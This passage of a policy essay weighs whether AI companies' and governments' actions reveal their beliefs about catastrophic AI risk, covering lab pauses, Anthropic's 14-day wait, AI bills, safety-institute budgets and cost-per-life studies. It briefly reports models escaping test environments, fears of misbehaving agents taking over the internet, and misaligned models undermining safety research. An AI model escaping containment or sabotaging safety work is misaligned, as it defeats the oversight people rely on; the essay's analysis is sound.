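Nate Soares thought the signatories were playing down the danger, because their letter opened by saying only that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and the right choice, because it let people who disagree about the danger sign the same request. The letter is therefore good evidence of broad support for preparing a slowdown, but not of what any one signatory believes about extinction.

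### A pause, and a larger training run

That summer, models at several companies got out of their test environments, most seriously at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had partly halted its work to deal with the problem. In August the company paused some of its training while it added monitoring, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

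OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to stop, so a leading company evidently can stop some of its work alone, at least for a few weeks. But this was the kind of pause any company might make after an accident. An airline that grounds its planes to replace a faulty part is protecting its passengers and its reputation, and it expects to fly again once the part is replaced. OpenAI's pause is therefore better evidence of how it responds to a failure that has already happened than of how it weighs a possible catastrophe.

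Pachocki called for labs to slow down voluntarily, and for binding rules, days after the new run began. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since he may not control the company's schedule and may have thought the new monitoring made this run safe enough. But delaying that run was the obvious way for OpenAI to act on his advice.

In his September essay, Amodei went further than his company's June proposal and said that companies must slow the pace of improvement now. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. Still, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps, but the only one he committed Anthropic to taking without waiting for others was giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Limits on the speed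 of progress would need agreement first among companies in democracies, with government help, and then among governments.

He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so trying to make them safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong. This is a sensible reason for delaying late instead of early that has nothing to do with rivals, and it is much like Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then wait before release.

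Karpf was less impressed by the proposal than Altman and Musk were, because he thinks the current race suits whoever can win market share and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is attractive to a company near the front even if the danger is small, since a slowdown that binds everyone also keeps rivals from overtaking it.

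### What Anthropic told investors

In October Anthropic had to explain its plans in a prospectus to investors, who would lose money if it stopped. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that Anthropic will bring in the outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the slowdown has to cover the whole industry to work. He also concluded that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop", because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

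Mowshowitz is summarising here, and lawyers tend to state the risks of losing to competitors as bluntly as they can. But the second conclusion is awkward for the company, because Amodei had written a month earlier that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control AI and must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". If Anthropic's business depends on recursive self-improvement, the company can hardly choose not to pursue it.

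Mills reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic needs to develop the best frontier models to succeed, and their abilities may therefore "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. Nolan quotes another passage, which warns that because Claude now does some of the company's safety research, misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. Under the 2023 policy, safety measures that fell too far behind would have triggered a pause, but by October 2026 Anthropic was describing that possibility to investors as a risk factor.

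Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, can't easily argue that its shareholders would never accept a pause, because outside shareholders have unusually little control over it. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a company of its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its founders could therefore slow down without outside shareholders removing them, though they would still need customers and money for computing power.

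### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would, on its own, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January.

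By contrast, Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. He is therefore willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals have to accept it too, as the race reading predicts. We would also expect this from someone who knows that Congress may never pass such a law.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short a 14-day wait is. In September he had compared Amodei's proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop the car. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer than 50. He supposes, optimistically, that once self-improvement takes off it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels of ability, in which case the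 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would let them work twice as fast as the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 7 days with the new one, so they lose only 7 days. In general

delay = 14 days × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

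If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 12.6 days, and it can never exceed 14. The rule delays Anthropic most when its models are speeding up research the most, which is sensible, but the delay is tiny. With a 90-day wait, the same speed-up would produce a delay of 81 days per generation.

The six-week delay in pretraining probably costs much more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay set that growth back by six weeks, Anthropic would earn about 16% less at any later date, or about $2.6 billion less in a quarter that would otherwise bring in $16.8 billion. The true loss is surely smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its current models, but it is unlikely to be zero. Anthropic accepted that loss when it had reason to worry about falling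 behind and no rival had agreed to do the same.

Anthropic's training delay is the best evidence in this sequence that the company will give something up for safety. Amodei disclosed the delay in an essay that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a sequel to September's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company's wider record is mixed, since it sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

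In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The race alone can explain why he calls a pause infeasible, but not why he calls it undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe differently about safety. So his conduct seems to fit a mixture of the race and benefits readings, in which he wants to go more slowly but would not want everyone to stop even if everyone could.

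### How they treat actual laws

A company's response to a bill tests its support for a slowdown better than general praise does, because the bill might pass. The first serious test was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A company that only competition kept from slowing down should have liked the bill, because it would have bound all of the leading American companies at once.

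OpenAI opposed the bill, writing that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left the company, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, although it would have covered xAI.

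In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise companies for weak precautions before any disaster had happened, because it thought the field too immature for detailed rules. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Holding companies liable after the event can work well for most accidents, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Amodei had recently put the chance of civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25%, so this was an odd power for his company to want removed. By June 2026 he had changed his view and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

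Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already joined certain federal or European arrangements, and trade groups whose members include Google and Meta lobbied against the bill. Anthropic deserves some credit for its support, but it was already publishing most of what the law requires.

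In 2025 Congress also considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and others were pushing for the ban. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A company can reasonably prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but this proposal didn't include a national law. The race to build AI can't explain why anyone who feared catastrophe would lobby for that.

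The companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections:

- Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money.
- Meta set up its own committees that year to support friendly candidates in state elections.
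- In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman's donations are the hardest part of OpenAI's record to reconcile with its July 2026 endorsement of tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. Meta's conduct is more consistent with its stated views, since its chief executive has never claimed to fear extinction from AI.

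In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law covering five elements, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and doesn't want companies to escape liability by complying with it. Amodei also supports three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up while American ones slow down. If Anthropic relies on recursive self-improvement to compete, a 60-to-90-day limit would hurt it more than most companies, which makes his proposal hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden others. But writing an essay takes little effort, and Mikhail Samin complains that Anthropic's lobbyists are much less forthright than its chief executive,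 which is a reason to watch what they say about particular bills.

### A condition that may never be met

Anthropic's June commitment may never require it to slow down. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that a promise to slow down only if every other frontier lab verifiably does so "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The blogger doesn't think Clark is cynical and admits he can't prove the company intended this, but he suspects that Anthropic has presented its own broken promise as a fact about the industry.

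The objection is strongest if the condition covers every lab in the world. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries, so one Chinese company could block it. Anthropic could have made a smaller promise, such as slowing down if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. Three labs could reach an agreement more easily than ten, and American inspectors could check all three.

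Anthropic's reply is that nobody yet has a way to verify a pause. Favaro and Clark wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Anyone who cheated could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. They noted that countries have solved similar problems before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but that building the methods and the trust took decades.

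Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure would make a slowdown harder to monitor. A large data centre is hard to hide, but nobody can tell from the outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers. This is why outside evaluators matter. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and Anthropic has begun working with them. That would make little sense if Anthropic wanted its condition for slowing down never to be met.

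But the problem of verification doesn't explain every step that companies decline to take alone. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed that the leading lab not use its best model for frontier research. The lab could still sell that model to customers and use it for safety work, so it would keep most of its income. No one else would have to agree. Rivals could use their own best models to catch up, but the leader would then have used its lead for safety, which is what careful companies say a lead is for.

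Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of Howard's proposal, so Anthropic accepts the principle and disagrees only about how long it can wait. Amodei could reply that a longer wait would soon let a less careful company take the lead. That might be right, but only Anthropic knows how large it thinks its lead is, and it hasn't explained how it chose 14 days.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow and AI self-improvement is already under way, a company that waits for a treaty is in practice choosing not to slow down. A developer who believed this and put the risk at 25% would have good reason to press for partial measures that can start sooner.

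### What would settle it

The clearest evidence would be how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded to a real proposal that all three stop training more powerful models for six months, with inspectors in each company and permission from the US government to cooperate. The permission matters because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product could break antitrust law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed the July letter. A company that refused could no longer say it was continuing only because its rivals were. It might still argue that Chinese companies would catch up, so the proposal would be a fairer test if the American lead were clearly longer than six months, or if the Chinese companies joined.

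Agreeing to a pause would count in favour of the race reading, but a short pause would also suit a company that mainly wants the benefits, and even a sceptical company might agree to one for good publicity. A longer pause would distinguish these motives better. A company that stops only because it fears catastrophe should be willing to extend the pause for as long as safety research is still reducing the risk substantially. One that wants the benefits soon would end the pause earlier, and one that doesn't believe in the danger would look for a way out as soon as it began losing customers.

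Companies could also run smaller tests without a treaty. If its lawyers thought it legal, Anthropic could promise to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt the same rule and let evaluators check it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could match the 14 days now, which would be a very small burden. Amodei has promised to stop if he ceases to believe that AI can be built safely. Evan Hubinger has already said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that evidently wasn't enough. Amodei could publish in advance what evidence would make him stop, so that outsiders could tell whether the company had kept its word.

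## What government spending and lawmaking imply about AI risk

Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and the employees who signed the July letter all want governments to help slow AI down. Governments have done little so far, so critics can apply the revealed-belief argument to them too. Officials who saw a 10% chance of losing their whole population would surely spend heavily and pass strict laws to prevent it. The United States spends roughly $10 million a year on its centre for testing AI models, and Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics can therefore conclude that officials must think the danger is tiny, whatever they say at summits.

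Beliefs are harder to infer from a budget than from a chief executive's decision. Amodei has stated his estimate of the risk, so it can be compared with his conduct. Hundreds of legislators and officials bargain over a budget, and they may settle on a figure that none of them thinks is right.

### What officials have said

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable AI models. Like the AI leaders' joint statement that May, the declaration gave no probability of such harm.

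Hardly any government has published a probability since. The British government publishes probabilities for other dangers. In its 2023 National Risk Register, it put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%, but it listed AI among the "chronic" risks, which it doesn't rate for likelihood. When an MP asked in February 2026 how adequate current risk modelling for frontier AI was, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered by describing the work of the government's AI Security Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

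The nearest thing to an official US estimate of the risk is Lina Khan's "maybe, like, 15 percent", which was a personal guess. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Donald Trump asked the AI companies in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" and has commissioned a report on the risks from his science advisers. Some members of Congress have been more specific about the danger. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office to explain a bill she drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte, lists loss of control as a risk alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

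### What they spend

The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It works with companies through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

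Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre's working budget is closer to $15 million, because it is also spending a $10 million loan from another federal fund over two years. According to ABC News, the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to the White House.

Nobody in Washington seems to defend this as the right amount. The administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that testing models "does require resources", according to FedScoop. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year, which he called "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal,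 saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needs (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress still hasn't settled the 2027 budget, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, 2026).

IFP added up the cost of each task that the administration's AI plan gives the centre and got $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also says the US would need to spend $850 million to match the share of public money that Britain spends on its AI institute. That looks high, because the US federal budget is only about four times Britain's, and four times the British institute's spending would be nearer $320 million.

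ABC News puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which makes the British budget roughly $80 million. Britain has a fifth of America's population, so it spends about 40 times as much per person. The British government set aside £240 million for its institute in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It added £120 million in October 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The addition came with a package of about £600 million, mostly for defence against AI-related threats to health and security, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

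Even Britain spends far more on promoting AI than on testing it. The £240 million was 12% of a £2 billion plan meant mainly to expand the use of AI. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was also investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### What the law requires

At the start of December 2026 the United States had no federal law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The federal government has mostly used its influence against such regulation. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, it has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier models because it fears slowing their development. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework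 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Congress has drafted AI legislation faster than usual. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Seven weeks later, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* praises that speed.

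Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from early December, compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which many people who worry about AI think is too late.

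DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers by June. New York's RAISE Act requires much the same of large developers as California's Senate Bill 53. The California law caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the act lists loss of control as one of those risks. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the act lets each company make the initial judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

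Britain has no comparable law. Its institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies. In Parliament, the MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review this voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, she complained that such testing hadn't stopped xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

### From a budget to a probability

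Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, described a way to infer a probability from a budget in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis starts with the probability of a disaster and works out how much is worth spending to prevent it. Posner ran the calculation backwards and called it inverse cost-benefit analysis:

implied probability = spending ÷ loss

He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered very conservative. At that value, spending $15 million a year implies an annual chance of about 1 in 40 million. At the usual American value of a statistical life, $10 million, the deaths of the 340 million people in the United States alone would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and the same spending implies an annual chance of about 1 in 230 million.

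These numbers look more damning than they should because the division assumes that the spending would remove all of the risk, which a testing centre obviously wouldn't do. In the rule p × L × r > C, this sets r, the share of the risk that the spending removes, to 100%. A fairer calculation would first multiply the loss by a realistic value of r.

The table uses the $3.4 quadrillion loss and two budgets, the centre's present $15 million and the $100 million that Obernolte proposed.

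| Share of the risk the money removes | Implied probability at $15 million | Implied probability at $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 34 million |
| 1% | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 340,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 0.00001% | 4% | 29% |

A government that spends $15 million might therefore think the danger is negligible, or it might think there is a 4% chance of extinction and that the centre removes only one ten-millionth of that risk. For this budget to be consistent with Musk's 10%, officials would have to think the centre removes less than one twenty-millionth. Nobody has measured what share it removes, so this method alone can't show which of these the government believes.

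The inputs are uncertain in other ways too. The government also works on the subject outside the centre. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in 2026, including the centre's $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and the armed forces and intelligence agencies presumably do some work of their own. But the centre spends part of its money on studying Chinese models and helping American companies sell AI abroad. Evan Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so comparing the result with it requires counting ten years of budgets, which makes every implied probability ten times higher.

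The method also fails if the loss has no upper limit, because any finite budget divided by an infinite loss implies a probability of zero. Judges face a similar difficulty. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) discusses lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Courts dismissed the suits without ruling on the danger, and Johnson thinks the usual test for an injunction begins to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the planet.

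A refusal to spend more would be better evidence than the existing budget, because it would put an upper limit on how likely officials think catastrophe is. If Obernolte's extra $80 million a year would have removed 0.001% of the risk, a legislator who voted against it would be acting as if the chance of catastrophe was below 0.24%. But Obernolte withdrew the amendment before a vote, and the committee's chairman, who said he also favoured a higher figure, was worried about the bill's chances later on.

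Laws cost the Treasury very little, so a calculation based on budgets misses them. Their main cost falls on companies and economic growth. If a strict licensing law cost the American economy $30 billion a year, about 0.1% of GDP, and removed 1% of the risk, it would be worth passing if the probability of catastrophe were above about 0.09%. That is far below most published estimates by AI experts. Someone who puts the risk at even 1% and still opposes the law must think it would remove less than 0.1% of the risk or cost much more than $30 billion, perhaps because it would give China the lead.

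### Jones's estimate of the right budget

Charles Jones's 2025 paper works in the ordinary direction, from a risk to a budget. In words, his equation for the best division of a country's income is

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones guesses it is at least 0.01. He assumes the risk is 1%. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of consumption at the American average of $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.8%, so the country should spend at least that share of its GDP on reducing the risk.

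Optimal spending is much higher in Jones's full model. The model has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People in the model care only about themselves, not future generations. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs.

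Jones argues that such sums are not absurd, because the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The comparison is also limited as evidence about governments. Much of the loss came from individuals who stayed home because people around them were dying, and people do not yet have such a visible reason to act on AI risk.

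In a third of Jones's simulations, the right amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the risk in his main assumptions from 1% to 0.1%, or making the money one-fifth as effective, also brings the right amount to zero.

However, the January 2025 version of the paper seems to miscount costs. Jones calculates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people with the values assumed in the model should reject it. The model appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending, although the spending lasts for ten.

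Counting the cost of spending in all ten years means the risk must be ten times higher to justify the same level of spending. With a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile only above about 2.4%. A 10% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP. So someone who believes the lab leaders' lower estimates still reaches Jones's conclusion, which for the United States means spending more than $4 trillion a year. No government could usefully spend that much on AI safety, so in practice the advice would be to fund everything that has a reasonable chance of working.

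The corrected model also gives weaker grounds for criticising governments. If money is as ineffective as Jones assumes, spending almost nothing is consistent with any probability of catastrophe below about 2.4%, not just one in a million. But he bases that assumption on enormous sums. The first $100 million would probably fund the easiest and most useful work, and might well achieve much more per dollar than a trillion-dollar programme would on average.

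### Why a worried government might do little

Elections are the most familiar reason officials might not act even if they think the danger is large. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of catastrophe during a four-year term is about 4%, so a president who does nothing will probably leave office without a disaster. A president who prevents one gets no credit, because nobody sees it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending after natural disasters but not for spending to prepare for them. After extinction, no voters would be left to punish anyone. But the president would die too, and a 4% chance of that is a high personal risk. Short horizons therefore explain inaction better if officials also think they can't do much about the danger.

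Safety is also a public good. If one country makes AI safer, everyone benefits, so each government would like another to pay. A government that counts only its own citizens ignores most of the gain, since even Americans are only about 4% of the world's people. Governments could therefore spend little on safety without believing that the probability of catastrophe is low. But free-riding predicts that small countries will leave the work to large ones, whereas Britain has spent eight times as much as the United States. Free-riding is also a weak justification for low spending by a country as large as the United States, since the $3.4 quadrillion loss in Posner's formula excludes foreigners.

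Fear of losing to China better explains light regulation. Companies use the same argument about their rivals to justify racing, and it can hold at any probability of catastrophe. It doesn't explain a small testing budget, because the testing centre doesn't slow anyone down. NIST uses competition as a reason to spend more. Gates and Szakal list "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" and the analysis of advanced Chinese models among the purposes of its proposed $17 million increase.

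Officials may also not know what works. The same uncertainty could excuse the companies' small safety budgets, even if the risk is 10%. But it is usually a reason to fund research, which costs little compared with the stakes. IFP says that testing AI models for hidden backdoors is still an open research problem, and that the centre could hire many more people before additional hires stopped being useful.

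Doubt about the experts is the only common explanation that depends on a low probability. An official who thinks that AI researchers exaggerate the risk holds a lower estimate than they do, even if he has never put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the forecasts gives him reasonable grounds for doubt, and so do the experts' conflicts of interest. Johnson noticed the same problem with the collider, where every potential expert witness had a personal stake. Physicists wanted to keep their careers, and the people who feared the machine thought it might kill them. A senator who listens to Amodei on AI has a similar problem, because Amodei runs an AI company.

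Only very strong doubt would justify doing nothing, though. Suppose a senator thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the researchers know what they are talking about, and no danger if they don't. If they put the risk at 10%, his own estimate should be 1%, which makes the expected loss to Americans $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. A senator who distrusts what the companies tell him also has a particular reason to want a well-funded government centre that can test their models and publish what it finds, but the American centre has stopped publishing.

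## How governments price a life in other programmes

To infer a probability from an AI budget, an observer has to assume that a government pays roughly the same to prevent a death whatever the cause. Economists expect this of a well-informed person. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) describes someone who chooses a job, a neighbourhood and how much to spend on her health. If she knows the risks, she will put the same price on a given risk in each choice, because otherwise she could live longer at no extra cost by moving money to wherever it buys the most safety. If a government behaved like her, it would have one price for a life, and its budget for any danger would show how large it thought the danger was.

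We can check whether governments behave like this by looking at dangers whose odds officials know. The US government counts car crash deaths every year, for example, so we don't have to infer what it believes about that risk. If spending per life varies enormously among such dangers, different beliefs about probability can't be the main reason.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

The largest comparison is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), from a Harvard team led by Tammy Tengs. The team searched published economic analyses for measures that lower Americans' chance of dying early, including medical treatments, safety rules and pollution controls. They calculated each measure's cost per life-year saved, which is its cost divided by the years of life it is expected to add. Where they could, they revised the published estimates to fit common definitions,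 with costs in 1993 dollars.

"Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness" contains 587 estimates of the cost of saving a year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while controlling chloroform from paper mills would have cost $99 billion per life-year.

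Tengs later summarised the research for the NCPA, a free-market think tank. In her examples, a measure's cost seemed to have little effect on whether people got it. The shares are experts' estimates for 1992.

| Measure | Cost per life-year saved (1993 dollars) | Share of the people or sites concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Advising pregnant smokers to quit | Saves money | 80% |
| Sickle cell screening and treatment for Black newborns | $236 | 80% |
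| Heart transplants | $158,000 | About 55% |
| Seat belts on school buses | $2.8 million | 3% |
| Radiation controls at phosphorus plants | $5.4 million | 100% |

In a 1996 study, Tengs and John Graham, who ran Harvard's centre for risk analysis, examined the 185 measures for which they had national figures. They estimated that the United States was spending $21.4 billion a year on them and saving 592,000 life-years. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1.23 million life-years, and about 60,200 more people a year. Graham called the difference "statistical murder". Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives and been $31.1 billion a year better off. This gain exceeds total spending because some of the neglected measures save more money than they cost.

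### The price of a federal rule

John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, had already compared federal regulations in *A Review of the Record* (1986). He found 44 proposed, adopted or rejected rules with reasonably complete figures and ranked them by cost per life saved, in 1984 dollars. He started from the agencies' estimates but replaced their risk figures in 12 cases, and often assumed that safety rules would work only about half as well as the agencies hoped. He counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life.

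His full table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, begins with a 1967 rule requiring steering columns that collapse in a crash, which saved 1,300 lives a year at $100,000 each. It ends with a 1985 proposal to limit formaldehyde in workplaces, which would have saved one life a century at a cost of $72 billion. A limit on workers' exposure to arsenic, which the government adopted in 1978, cost $92.5 million per life, nearly 1,000 times as much as the steering columns. The median cancer rule cost 75 times as much as the median safety rule.

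In 1992 the White House budget office, OMB, published a ranking of 50 rules with a similar range of costs, from several hundred thousand dollars per life to billions. Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, extended his earlier list to 76 rules from 1967 to 2001 and still found wide differences. Cancer rules were less cost-effective than rules on accidents and heart disease.

### What the critics found

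Many of the most expensive measures on these lists were never carried out. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study and found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had carried out only 11. Of the 31 bans on asbestos products, the EPA never adopted ten, and a court struck down the rest in 1991. Nobody had proposed the chloroform rule for paper mills, yet Graham wrote as if companies were paying for it.

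This matters for the figure of 60,200 lives, because money can't be moved out of a programme that isn't spending any. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed no implementation for only 20 of their 185 measures. Heinzerling worked out from this that they must have treated at least 59 unissued environmental rules as partly in force. Tengs answered that, according to the experts she consulted, some companies might have adopted the controls voluntarily, which is hard to believe of controls that cost millions of dollars per life saved.

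Heinzerling also objects that the studies leave out most of what environmental rules are for. Besides causing cancer, toxic chemicals damage lungs, nerves and fertility and harm wildlife, but a count of lives saved leaves out the benefit of preventing these other harms. Richard Parker, a law professor, describes an extreme case in an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A third study of federal rules, by Robert Hahn, assigned a benefit of zero to 41 of its 136 rules, including one that protected 3.9 million farm workers from pesticide poisoning.

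The most technical dispute is over discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Morrall discounted at 10% a year, and Tengs and Graham at 5%. Cancer often appears decades after exposure, so discounting makes cancer rules look much worse. At 5%, preventing a death in 30 years counts for less than a quarter as much as preventing one today. Heinzerling points out that at the same rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

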